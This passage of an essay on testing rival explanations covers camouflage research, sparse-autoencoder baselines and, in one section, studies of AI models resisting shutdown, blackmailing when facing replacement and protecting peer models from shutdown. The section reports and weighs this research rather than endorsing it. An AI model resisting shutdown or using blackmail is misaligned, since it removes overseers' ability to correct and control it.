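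On one point Thayer made a risky prediction and was right. Roosevelt, who had tried it with a white towel, denied that white could match the sky at night. Thayer told his readers to raise a dark cushion a few feet above an open field on a moonless night, sit on the ground nearby and have a helper lay a white cloth over the part that showed above the horizon. He predicted that the covered part would vanish into the sky. Francis Allen explained that on such a night the light comes from the sky, and a white surface that only reflects it cannot be brighter than its source. Thayer also cited the *Titanic*, which had sunk that April. The lookout had not seen the white iceberg until the ship was almost upon it, while survivors in a boat two miles off could see the dark ship against the stars. Thayer had specified the light, the viewpoint and the result in advance, though none of this proves that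 a white rump saves pronghorns from wolves.

Francis Allen did not think Thayer had proved his main claim. He called Thayer's manner "cocksure", complained that the book stated conjectures as facts, and conceded that Thayer might have been mistaken about where peacocks live. Barbour, in *A Different Aspect of the Case of Roosevelt vs. Thayer*, still found Allen's remarks "very unfair" to Thayer's opponents.

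### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Both of Thayer's faults have counterparts in research on neural networks. A researcher who ablates a component and sees no change in behaviour may say that other components compensated for its loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in this field, notes that networks do sometimes compensate this way, which researchers call the hydra effect. The explanation is reasonable if the researcher also ablates the supposed substitutes. Otherwise, the researcher can use it to explain away any ablation that has no effect, as Thayer used the critical moment to explain away any conspicuous bird.

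The counterpart of the hour-long search is easier to measure. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Many researchers think that the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers, so that each number takes part in several of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to separate them again. It rewrites the list, x, as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

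x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each z is the amount of that pattern in the text. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping almost all the z values at zero. They hope each pattern, or *feature*, will then correspond to one concept, such as legal language.

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict which other words or passages will activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions. A high score seems to show that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

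Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared the trained model with its state before training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. One kind of copy kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. As a control, they fed a trained model new random numbers each time a word occurred, so even the same word had a different input each time. They trained autoencoders on all of these and scored a hundred features from each.

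In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The scoring procedure was therefore detecting something that survives when the weights are random. Heap and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from the text. Many words are rare and have a definite meaning, and a random network still responds consistently to the same word. Their other measurements fit this explanation and show a difference that the usual score did not capture. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, whereas features from the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in the later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

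Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and other results would contradict that conclusion. In their smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. An earlier study of one-layer transformers found that the scores separated trained networks from random ones, and a study of networks trained on chess games found much more meaningful structure in the trained versions. The comparison with random networks is worth running because it can support the method.

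In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model trained and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. One common test picks the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment or a programming language. An autoencoder with a random, frozen dictionary scored 0.70 on this test, the same as a fully trained one, while guessing would score 0.50. The dictionary had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues explain that in a set of that size some will track a concept by luck. If each feature independently had one chance in ten thousand of tracking the concept, at least one would do so more than 99.9% of the time. Picking the best feature is like Thayer's search for a background that matched an animal, but with more candidates to choose from.

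Their other comparisons are less one-sided than the summary figures suggest. The baselines scored close to trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in editing facts inside the model (0.73 against 0.72). But the closest matches came from a version that was only partly random, because training could move each pattern some way from its starting point. With a completely frozen dictionary, the editing score was about 0.6 and the activations were reconstructed much less accurately, so training does contribute something.

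Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth kind recovered 43%. They present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

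### Baselines for a dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the photographs. It had tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the scan without allowing for the number of tests. The arithmetic is the same as for Thayer's backgrounds. If sixty independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

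The paper repeats the trick with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. From its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected analysis picks out several places that appear to encode whether a sentence is favourable. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these. It would not remove effects that are well above chance and equally large in a random network, and for those the paper recommends baselines built from the network itself:

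- the same architecture with random weights, which shows what the design and the input produce without training;
- a network with only one block of layers reset, which shows whether the result depends on what that block learned;
- a partly trained copy, which shows whether the result appears before the behaviour it is supposed to explain;
- shuffled labels, for instance with "favourable" and "unfavourable" assigned to the sentences at random, which show how well the method can fit a pattern that does not exist.

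These tests can take little compute. If the real network's result beats those of all twenty random networks, the probability of beating them all by luck is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%. Some of the baselines need only one run of the model.

The paper answers the objection that better methods will solve the problem by pointing out that many of the improvements so far have been statistical safeguards, introduced one method at a time. Others would judge an explanation by its practical usefulness, but the paper argues that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Thayer's hour with a bird would have been acceptable as exploratory work if he had then tested the background he found on other birds or in other places.

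A result that beats every random network may still not identify the mechanism. According to the paper, this is the deeper problem, because several incompatible circuits can reproduce the same behaviour equally well, even after researchers select for accuracy and small size.

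## List the other explanations: Cott's classification of animal colour

A researcher choosing between several mechanisms that could each have produced a result needs a list of them, preferably before running the tests.

In his 1890 essay *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the American geologist Chamberlin gave a psychological reason for listing the other explanations early. He wrote that as soon as a person thinks of an original explanation that seems satisfactory, "affection for his intellectual child springs into existence", and that this affection grows as the explanation develops into a theory. His remedy was to develop several hypotheses at once so that none becomes the favourite, whereas Thayer had only one and defended it for sixteen years.

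Leaving out a rival explanation also inflates the probabilities of the others, even for someone with no favourite. Suppose a naturalist wants to know why skunks are white on top and gives equal chances to two explanations, that the white matches the sky, as the Thayers believed, and that it has no function. He thinks a white back had a 90% chance of evolving if the first is right and a 10% chance if the second is. The white back then makes sky-matching 90% likely. Now suppose he includes a third explanation, that the white warns predators, and starts all three with equal chances. If he thinks a white back had a 60% chance of evolving as a warning, the probability of sky-matching drops to 56% and that of warning is 38%, although he has learned nothing new about skunks.

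*Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects the method to a dispute in statistics. In null hypothesis testing, a researcher asks whether the data would be surprising if there were no effect. In model selection, the researcher compares several explanations on the same data. The naturalist with two possibilities was doing something close to null hypothesis testing, and his result looked much stronger than it was.

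More than one hypothesis on the list may turn out to be right. SERC, a science education centre at Carleton College, gives the example of the Great Lakes, where river erosion, glacial erosion and movements of the earth's crust probably all helped form the basins. A geologist looking for a single cause could have found good evidence for any of the three and stopped there.

### Concealment, advertisement and disguise

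Hugh Cott, a Cambridge zoologist and skilled illustrator, listed the other explanations for animal colour in *Adaptive Coloration in Animals* (1940), a book of some 500 pages. He had written his thesis on the colours of frogs and toads, and he knew from experience how well camouflage can work. He once waited for hours to photograph a partridge returning to her nest, then gave up and took a few pictures of the nest, which he thought was empty. The developed pictures showed that she had been sitting there all along.

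Cott divided his book into three parts, on concealment, advertisement and disguise. Concealment makes an animal hard to see, while advertisement makes it easy to see, mainly as a warning. With disguise, a viewer sees the animal, or part of it, but mistakes it for something else, such as a twig, a flower or a more dangerous species.

Each part contains several methods. The scheme is useful for testing because each method implies something about the animal besides its colour. For example, a moth that looks like bark gains nothing from the resemblance on a green leaf, so it should rest on bark. The table lists the habits Cott described and others that follow from how each method works.

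| Method | Expected behaviour and habitat | Expected taste or weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Concealment:** resembling the general colour of the surroundings | Keeps still and stays where the colour matches, or changes colour with the background | Usually edible |
| Countershading | Keeps its dark side towards the light | Usually edible |
| Disruptive coloration | Rests in the posture that lines up its markings | Usually edible |
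| Hiding the cast shadow | Crouches, flattens its body or has fringes along its edge | Usually edible |
| **Advertisement:** warning coloration | Moves slowly, often lives in groups, is active by day and displays when threatened | Distasteful, venomous or otherwise armed |
| **Disguise:** resembling a particular object | Rests among such objects in a suitable pose; may sway in the wind or play dead | Usually edible |
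| Marks that deflect an attack | Has the marks away from its head and escapes in the other direction | Usually edible |
| Luring prey | Waits where its prey comes to feed | May be either, since the colour is aimed at prey |
| Mimicry of another species | Lives where predators know the other species, and often moves like it | Edible if it is bluffing; distasteful if both species share the warning |

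The four-eyed butterflyfish, one of Cott's examples, shows how specific such expectations can be. It has a dark band hiding its real eye and a false eye near its tail. Cott described it swimming slowly tail first, then darting off head first when disturbed. A predator that aims at the false eye and expects the fish to flee in that direction will miss. If the spot resembled an eye only by chance, the fish would have no reason to swim backwards.

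Thayer had himself proposed a deflecting mark in 1903. He thought a stalking tiger would notice a peacock's long tail as soon as the bird moved and would spring at the tail, a yard behind any vital part. He admitted that the tail was designed "for conspicuousness in motion". This mechanism differs from concealment, but Thayer classed the two together because both helped the bird to escape.

### The skunk

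The skunk is useful for comparing Thayer with one of his rivals because Thayer explained its colours more than once. His 1903 rule was that whichever part of the pattern matches the background disappears. This is true of any black-and-white object, so it cannot explain why skunks in particular are black and white. By 1909 the Thayers had made the more specific claim that the white is a picture of the sky.

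Cott classed the white on a skunk's back as a warning. He compared the stripes and spots of skunks, which are active at night, to a policeman's white gloves. His explanation and Thayer's both predict white on the back, but they differ in nearly every other way.

| Question | If the white matches the sky | If the white is a warning | What naturalists find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose eyes matter? | Those of small animals low enough to see the skunk's back against the sky | Those of predators large enough to kill a skunk | Skunks meet both |
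| Should a white back go with a chemical weapon? | No; other small night hunters need to approach prey too | Yes | Skunks spray; most weasels and cats of similar habits have no white back |
| What should the skunk do when it notices a predator? | Nothing in particular | Stand its ground and make itself noticed | It often stamps its feet and raises its tail before it sprays |
| Should a predator's experience matter? | No | Yes; those that know skunks should keep away | Experienced predators do keep away |
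| What would happen to a skunk dyed brown? | It would catch less prey | More predators would approach it | Experiments with stuffed skunks bear on the warning, but not on the hunting |

Two modern studies fill in the last column. Stankowich, Caro and Cox (2011), in *Bold Coloration and the Evolution of Aposematism in Terrestrial Carnivores*, compared species across the carnivore family tree and found that bold, contrasting coats tend to occur in species that can spray foul secretions. Jennifer Hunter (2009), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, set out stuffed skunks and grey foxes in California, some in their natural colours and some in each other's. She found that predators with experience of skunks avoided both the colouring and the shape, so the white is only part of the warning. The shape matters for the comparison with Thayer because a predator that recognises a skunk by its outline has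 evidently seen the outline.

Suppose a weapon like the skunk's has a 90% chance of accompanying a warning colour but only a 5% chance of accompanying a white back that has some other function or none. When the naturalist learns that skunks spray, his probability for sky-matching falls from 56% to about 8%, and his probability for warning rises from 38% to about 92%. Examining more white backs could never have produced this change.

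The skunk does fail one of the expectations in Cott's scheme. He noted that warningly coloured animals are usually active by day, when their display can be seen, but skunks are active at night. His answer, the white gloves, is reasonable but needs the same scrutiny as Thayer's critical moment. It leads to the prediction that nocturnal animals should warn with pale and dark patches instead of the reds and yellows of many wasps and caterpillars, because colours fade in dim light while a white patch still shows. This prediction can be tested on animals other than the skunk.

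A skunk's white fur may both hide it from its prey and warn its predators. None of this evidence shows that a cricket can see a skunk approaching. But to support the claim that the white hides the skunk, the Thayers would have needed evidence that white-backed skunks catch more prey than dark ones.

### Thayer's case against warning colours

Taste distinguishes warning colours from concealing ones better than appearance does, and Thayer tried to use it in 1903. He pointed out that peacocks and pheasants are among the showiest birds, yet good to eat. This is a fair argument against the view that all bright colours are warnings, but it doesn't support concealment, because one would also expect bright, edible birds if the colours attract mates.

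He had more trouble with the butterflies of tropical America, where several only distantly related groups share nearly the same pattern of red, yellow and black. Naturalists explained this as mimicry, in which edible species resemble distasteful ones or distasteful species share one warning pattern. Thayer suggested that the butterflies all resembled the same abundant flower, and he named an orchid with similar colours. He thought that if they also tasted alike, they might have been eating similar food, just as the spruce grouse tastes of the spruce it eats.

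Thayer's suggestion about food is plausible but does not help his case. Monarch butterflies, for example, get their poison from the milkweed they eat as caterpillars, and their orange wings still warn birds about it. Thayer used an answer about where a bad taste comes from, which is a question of mechanism or development, to avoid the functional question of whether the wings advertise it.

He also argued that rough copies would do if butterflies only needed to resemble each other, but many have sharply outlined spots and very fine shading, which a picture of a flower would require. He was right to look for something that the two explanations predict differently, but he assumed that birds would accept a rough copy. If birds inspect butterflies closely, mimicry also favours fine detail.

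Thayer did accept some warning colours, including those that another naturalist had reported in hornbills and wood hoopoes. He added that "every case demands special examination", a good rule that the 1909 book did not follow.

### What Cott kept and what he rejected

Cott kept countershading almost as Thayer had described it, calling it obliterative shading, and explained it with diagrams, models and photographs. In August 1940 he painted two coastal guns mounted on railway wagons, one in the conventional style and one with countershading, and had them photographed from aircraft. The countershaded gun was practically invisible in the pictures, though this test, like the one with the wooden eggs, used human viewers.

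Cott also kept disruptive coloration, but he added the requirements that the Thayers had left out. One effect, which he called differential blending, occurs when some of an animal's patches merge with the background while others stand out, so that the viewer sees fragments instead of a body. It is strongest where neighbouring patches differ sharply in tone. In another, "coincident" disruption, a marking runs across the boundary between two parts of the body. When certain frogs sit with their legs tucked in, for example, a band on the thigh lines up with bands on the shin and foot to form a single stripe that hides the leg.

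A frog whose bands do not line up could show Cott's version to be wrong. His version also explains why posture matters, since the bands join up only when the frog is at rest.

Cott did not accept that concealment is the main use of practically all animal colour. A third of his scheme covers animals that benefit from being noticed, and there he treats one species' resemblance to another as real, whereas Abbott Thayer had called it a mistake. Thayer's skunk on the snowfield is a good example of differential blending, but Cott could accept the optics and still conclude that the skunk's colours are a warning.

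### Sixteen green snakes

Cott put the field in order by collecting methods that others had proposed separately, defining them more carefully and setting out the habits that ought to go with each. He did not test most of them. Experiments make up a small part of the book. They include a trial in which fish that matched their tank survived better than fish that did not, and his own work on toads, which learned to leave bees alone after being stung. He wrote in the last chapter that the force of his argument was "cumulative in effect".

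The biologist Julian Huxley, in his introduction to Cott's book, praised Cott as a true follower of Darwin for proving his case by "sheer weight of example". The praise makes sense because many biologists of the 1930s doubted that selection had shaped animal colours at all. A 1936 textbook had predicted that warning colours and mimicry would lose their place in the theory of evolution or keep only a minor one. Cott's hundreds of detailed cases were a good reply to the claim that selection hardly ever shapes colour.

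Examples alone are a poor way to find out how often something happens. Cott's have this limitation, as did Thayer's, though Thayer had said that the number of his cases was the evidence. Cott gives a table of sixteen species of green tree-snake, for instance. To judge whether it shows that green hides a snake among leaves, a reader would also need to know how many tree-snakes are brown and how many ground snakes are green. If green were equally common in both places, the table would not support that explanation. Carl Hubbs, who admired the book, remarked in a 1942 review that Cott himself seemed concerned about the shortage of experiments on survival.

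Cott later noticed, while someone was skinning birds, that hornets came to some of the carcasses and ignored others, and he wondered whether the conspicuous species tasted worse. Between 1941 and 1946 he tested the flesh of many kinds of bird on hornets, cats and people. These tests could have shown that he was wrong, unlike further examples of well-hidden snakes.

### When every animal fits somewhere

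A list of categories can be as hard to refute as a single principle like Thayer's, which he could always defend by finding another background. Under Cott's scheme, an animal that is hard to see is concealed. If it is easy to see and tastes bad, it is advertising. If it is easy to see and tastes good, it may be a mimic, or bluffing, or drawing attacks to its tail. Because the scheme has a category for every combination of appearance and taste, the fact that an animal fits is not evidence for the scheme.

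The number of headings is also partly a matter of choice. Cott used three in his book, but in his wartime lectures to soldiers he listed nine kinds of visual deception, including smokescreens and dummies. Adding a heading always makes an awkward case easier to place.

The remedy is to assign the category from some of the facts and predict the rest. Suppose a biologist classifies a beetle by its colours alone, then predicts whether it tastes bad, whether it is active by day and whether it flees. These three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, so a guess has one chance in eight of being completely right. If the biologist instead chooses the category after learning all three answers, and has three categories that each predict a different combination, three of the eight combinations will fit a category. With eight such categories, every beetle will fit one, so the biologist learns nothing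 about beetles from the fit.

Cott's list may also be too short. He was writing about predators and prey, and his three main headings leave out protection from sunlight and disease, as well as sexual display, which may well explain a flamingo's pink or a peacock's train. Someone who treated his scheme as complete would repeat Thayer's mistake with more categories, because they would have to class the peacock's train as a warning or a disguise.

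### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, reported that some language models resisted being shut down while working through simple tasks. At least three explanations fit this observation. Many readers took it as self-preservation, which is a natural reading because an animal that behaved this way would probably be trying to stay alive. But the model may only be trying to finish its task, which it cannot do once it is off. Or the instructions may be ambiguous, so that a model told both to finish and to allow the shutdown misjudged which comes first.

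Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed the explanation from ambiguity in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using the same set-up. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting and found that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown had priority, the model stopped resisting. This result is better evidence than the written reasoning, which is not always a reliable record of what caused a model's behaviour.

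It does not fully separate the explanations, because a model with a weak tendency to preserve itself might also obey a clear order. A better test removes the conflict by leaving the model no unfinished task to protect when the request comes. Self-preservation still predicts resistance in that case, while the other two explanations predict none, and the models complied every time.

Palisade Research also tried clearer instructions. One version required the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was incomplete, and a stronger one added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, still often resisted. The stronger instruction is hard to call ambiguous, so although ambiguity may be enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in this set-up, it does not explain the behaviour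 of all the models.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a general drive to survive. They agreed with Nanda that much of the behaviour came from something like a drive to complete tasks, but they objected to descriptions of the Google DeepMind result as a refutation of their work. They also disputed how widely that result applied, because the sentence that had stopped the resistance in Google DeepMind's tests had not eliminated it in theirs. Both groups rejected the explanation that had made the story popular, but they still disagreed about how much of the behaviour better wording can remove.

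Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), has the favoured cause in its title. It covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which differed greatly in how often they resisted shutdown. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among those that sometimes did. Stronger and clearer instructions again made a difference, and so did where they were placed. The models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction in the system prompt, which holds the standing rules for a conversation, than one in the user's message. This is surprising because models generally learn to give the system prompt more authority, so an instruction there should leave less doubt about what comes first. None of the three explanations predicts this result, which suggests that the list is incomplete.

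Task completion may not explain other cases that look similar. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, which placed models in fictional workplaces, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even without a conflict over their goals. Explicit instructions did not reliably prevent it. Self-preservation might explain the blackmail, but we cannot assume so, because that explanation failed in Palisade's set-up.

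Fortune (2026) reported University of California research in which AI models acted to protect another model from shutdown. The researchers suggested several possible causes of this "peer preservation". The models could be reproducing a pattern from human writing, in which people protect those they care about. They could also have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something resembling "AI solidarity". The behaviour became more common when the models knew that other models existed in the scenario, but that fits all of these explanations, since a model can hardly protect a peer it doesn't know about. Replacing the threatened model with a human colleague would be a more informative test. The models should still protect the colleague if they have a general aversion to harm, but not if they are acting out of solidarity with other AIs.

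## Test the explanations against each other: experiments on animal camouflage

A partridge on her nest has mottled brown feathers, a paler underside, grass around her and a habit of sitting still. Any of these might hide her. Someone who only watches partridges can't tell how much each feature contributes, because the features nearly always occur together. An experimenter can separate their effects by changing one and leaving the others alone.

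### Bird skins in the treetops

Francis Allen saw in 1912 that Roosevelt's best argument against Thayer needed a test of this kind. Roosevelt had suggested that forest cover is so varied that any motionless animal is hard to find in it, whatever its colour. If he was right, the colours of forest birds do not help to hide them, and selection cannot have kept the colours for that purpose. Allen answered that Roosevelt's suggestion did not explain why treetop birds tend to be brilliantly coloured, whereas sea birds are mostly white, grey and black. He thought only an experiment could settle the matter, and proposed distributing the skins of forest birds and sea birds "impartially in the treetops" of a thick wood to see whether one sort was easier to spot.

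Skins do not move, so neither sort would gain from stillness or wariness, and both would have the same cover. Roosevelt's explanation predicts that people will find both sorts equally hard to see. If colour conceals, they should find more of the sea birds. The result could have counted against either man's explanation, because nobody would choose a perch to suit a particular bird. The experimenter would also know how many skins were in the trees, and so how many the observers had missed, which no field naturalist knows about live birds.

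A fair version of the proposed trial would use skins of similar size, because many sea birds are much larger than most forest birds. Even if the forest birds clearly won, the trial would not show whether their general hue, their pattern or their shading from back to belly had helped.

### Eighty thousand stomachs

W. L. McAtee, of the US Biological Survey, used evidence that did not depend on human eyes. The Survey had spent forty-five years collecting birds and identifying what was in their stomachs. In 1932 McAtee published the results for about 80,000 birds. They included 237,399 identifications of animals the birds had eaten, nearly nine-tenths of them insects and other arthropods. He reasoned that if protective colours and other defences worked, birds would eat protected animals less than others. He concluded that birds eat animals of practically every kind roughly in proportion to their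 numbers, much as if "there were no such thing as protective adaptations".

Nobody had picked these examples to fit a theory, and the predators were wild birds. But to show that predators take animals in proportion to their numbers, McAtee needed to know how many of each animal there were. *Recent Literature* (1932), the review column of *The Auk*, reports that he compared each family's share of the identifications in its order with its share of the order's species. A family with many species may still have few individuals for a bird to find. William Henry Burt (1932), in *McAtee on the Effectiveness in Nature of the So-Called Protective Adaptations*, objected that the critical figure was the proportion of each species' total population that birds had eaten.

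Suppose a wood holds 100,000 brown beetles that match the bark and 10,000 red ones that do not, and that birds eat 5% of the brown beetles and 10% of the red. The birds eat 5,000 brown beetles and 1,000 red ones, so the camouflaged beetles make up five-sixths of the food, although each was only half as likely to be eaten. The effect of the camouflage is visible only if someone also counts the living beetles, because the red ones are 9% of the population but 17% of the food. The brown beetles may also be common partly because they are hard to find. Burt suggested this about sparrows and mice, which McAtee had cited as well-camouflaged animals that birds eat in large numbers.

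Burt's other main objection was that natural selection works on differences between individuals of the same species. Birds could eat two species of moth exactly in proportion to their numbers and still take the most visible members of each, and McAtee's totals could not show this.

He did cite one comparison within a species. Predators had taken 325 birds from a flock of 3,443 domestic fowls, some barred and some of a single colour. The plain birds, supposedly the more conspicuous, were 10.06% of the flock and 10.77% of the losses. McAtee thought the closeness of the two figures was evidence against protective coloration. Burt pointed out that the plain birds had done slightly worse, and that a small difference could matter if it lasted long enough. The flock was too small to settle the point, since the percentages imply that predators took only about 35 plain birds. A plain bird's true risk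 could have been anything from about 25% lower than a barred bird's to about 50% higher.

### The same fish in two tanks

The biologist Francis Sumner tested background matching directly in the 1930s using mosquitofish, which slowly become paler or darker to match their surroundings. He kept some in white tanks and some in black ones until their tone had changed. Then he put equal numbers of pale and dark fish in each of two tanks, one white and one black, and let a penguin and a night heron hunt them. *Recent Literature* (1936) gives the results.

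| Tank | Pale fish, as a share of those eaten | Dark fish, as a share of those eaten |
|---|---|---|
| White | 39% | 61% |
| Black | 74% | 26% |

The result from the white tank alone would have fit several explanations. Dark fish might swim more slowly, for example, or the birds might prefer them. In either case, the birds should also have taken more dark fish in the black tank, but there they took far fewer dark fish than pale ones. The difference between the tanks was how well the fish matched the background.

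The two results also give a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose a mismatch with the background multiplies a fish's risk by *m*, and being dark multiplies it by *k* in either tank. In the white tank both factors apply to the dark fish, so *km* = 61/39, or about 1.56. In the black tank *m* applies to the pale fish and *k* to the dark fish, so *m/k* = 74/26, or about 2.85. Multiplying the two equations gives *m*² ≈ 4.45, so a mismatch roughly doubled a fish's risk. The value of *k* is about 0.74, which may mean that dark fish were slightly harder to catch in both tanks, or only that matching worked better in the black tank.

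Accounts of Cott's 1940 book give different figures for what is probably the same trial. They report that 64% of the fish that matched a pale background survived, against 42% of those that did not match it. These are survival rates for each group, whereas Sumner's 61% and 39% are shares of the fish that died. The two sets agree well. If 36% of the matching fish and 58% of the others died, the others made up 58/94 of the deaths, or about 62%.

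Sumner agreed with McAtee that which insects birds eat depends mainly on availability, but he rejected the conclusion that protective colours have little or no effect. The beetle example shows how these two positions are consistent. Sumner also valued Thayer's optics but sharply criticised the claim that all animal colours conceal. He regretted that such extravagant claims had led many biologists to discard the whole theory of protective coloration, including the part his fish experiments supported.

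### Moths with the same patches in different places

Few people followed Sumner's example. In their review *Animal Camouflage*, Cuthill and Troscianko (2009) say they think Cott's drawings and arguments held back further study for about half a century, because they were so persuasive that he seemed to have "solved" camouflage.

Disruptive coloration was one of the ideas that had become standard textbook material on this basis. It is hard to test by observation because the same patches can both match the background and break up the animal's outline. Bark-coloured blotches along the edges of a moth's wings do both, so every well-hidden moth of this kind is equally good evidence for background matching and for disruption.

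In 2005 Cuthill, Stevens and colleagues published *Disruptive coloration and background pattern matching*, which separated the two effects by changing the position of the patches on artificial moths. They made triangular moths, baited each with a dead mealworm, pinned them to oak trees in natural woodland and recorded how quickly the mealworms disappeared.

| Artificial moth | Matches the colours of bark? | Has a pattern? | Breaks up the outline? |
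|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and black, with patches at the edge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown and black, with patches inside the edge (two versions) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain brown | In part | No | No |
| Plain black | In part | No | No |

The moths with patches at the edge survived best, those with patches inside came next, and the plain ones did worst. Background matching alone cannot explain why edge patches did better than inside patches, since both matched the bark, and disruption of the outline cannot explain why inside patches did better than plain colours. Both mechanisms therefore contribute to survival. Using two versions of the inside pattern made it less likely that the result depended on one unlucky arrangement, and including plain moths in both colours guarded against the possibility that one colour provided all the camouflage.

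The University of Bristol (2005) announced the result as the first experimental evidence that camouflage deceives birds in the same way as it deceives people. The words "in the same way" are important because Sumner's work with a night heron had already shown that a bird can overlook prey that matches its background. The moth experiment gave evidence about how a pattern misleads a bird.

Stevens and Cuthill later tested the explanation in more detail with a computer model of edge detection based on what was known of birds' vision. In the model, the sharp boundaries between patches could mask the weaker boundary between the moth and the tree, and the model's results predicted which artificial moths survived. In another experiment, Cuthill and a colleague gave the artificial moths dyed pastry bodies and found that birds took fewer of them when the wing pattern continued across the body. Cott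 had described the same effect in frogs whose leg bands line up at rest.

Experiments with artificial moths can show that disruption works, but not that real animals use it. As evidence that they do, Cuthill and Troscianko cite a small marine crustacean that is brown with white spots, like the seaweed it lives on. Background matching explains the colours, but the white patches also meet the edge of the animal's body more often than they would by chance, as expected if selection had also favoured disruption.

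One of Cott's stronger claims, that the patches that do not blend in should stand out as much as possible from the background, is still in dispute. Cuthill and Troscianko call the problem the Friesian Cow Paradox. If Cott was right, a black-and-white cow should be harder to recognise among black and grey rocks than a black-and-grey cow, because white contrasts most strongly with black. But one would expect the white patches to attract attention, and a predator that came to inspect them would find the cow. By 2009 three experiments had tested the claim, with conflicting results. The evidence that patches at the edge help is therefore much better than the evidence that they should stand out as much as possible.

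A similar design can separate background matching from masquerade, in which an animal resembles something uninteresting, such as a leaf. If someone moves the animal onto a contrasting background, background matching stops working, but an insect that looks like a leaf should still look like a leaf. Cuthill and Troscianko suggested this as a thought experiment and knew of nobody who had tried it.

*Functional and evolutionary synergy of trait components* (2025), a study of katydids (relatives of crickets, some of which have leaf-like wings), comes close to carrying it out. The researchers pinned artificial wings to brown bark. The wings came in three colours (leaf green, bark brown and an unnatural blue) and three shapes (an oval leaf, a long leaf and a rectangle). A green wing does not match bark, so if it survives well, matching is not the reason. The blue wings tested whether birds were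 just wary of anything strange. Colour and shape both improved survival, but their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects, so varying the shape in only one colour would have given a misleading estimate of what shape contributes.

### Caterpillars in the wood

Countershading, Thayer's own discovery, was harder to establish than disruption because several other explanations also predict a dark back and a pale belly. Cuthill and Troscianko describe two. If predators such as hawks attack mostly from above, only the back needs to match the ground. If dark pigment protects against ultraviolet light, only the parts that face the sun need it. In either case, an animal that uses resources to make pigment can save them by leaving its belly pale. An animal could therefore be dark above and pale below even if the pattern did nothing to cancel its shading.

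In the title of a 1988 paper, Kiltie asked whether countershading was "universally deceptive or deceptively universal". He also measured grey squirrels and found that the pale belly partly offsets the shadow when the squirrel is horizontal but not when it is climbing a trunk. In 2004 Ruxton, Speed and Kelly were still asking what the adaptive function of countershading was, "if anything". They did not dispute that the pattern is common, which Thayer had treated as evidence for his explanation. But its frequency supports every explanation that predicts the same pattern.

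In *Can't tell the caterpillars from the trees*, Rowland, Cuthill and colleagues (2008) made artificial caterpillars from green pastry and left them in a wood for wild birds to find. Some were countershaded, with a dark top and a light underside, some were the reverse, and some were a single shade. The plain dark caterpillars tested whether matching the background was enough. The reversed ones had the same two greens and the same boundary between them, so they tested whether any two-tone pattern would do. The countershaded caterpillars survived better than the plain ones, and still did when the researchers fixed the prey to the undersides of branches, where many caterpillars rest.

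This result favours countershading but does not quite show that cancelling shadows caused the advantage. To a bird looking straight down, a countershaded caterpillar is dark green and a reversed one is light green, so the reversed one may be easier to see because its back is the wrong shade. Cuthill, Sanghera and colleagues (2016) also calculated, in *Optimizing countershading camouflage*, that such a sharp boundary between the greens is right only in direct sunlight from overhead, whereas Rowland's caterpillars had spent whole days in woodland while the sun moved. The advantage might have come from disruption, or handling might have smudged the pastry into something more like a gradient. Cuthill and Ruxton had also worked on the 2008 experiment, so they were criticising their own evidence.

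### Sun and shade

The 2016 experiment tested a prediction that follows from Thayer's explanation but from few of its rivals. If countershading works by cancelling the shading on the body, the best pattern must depend on the light. An animal in direct sun needs a fairly abrupt change from dark to pale, whereas one under an overcast sky needs a gentle change. Each pattern should therefore be harder to see than the other in the light it suits.

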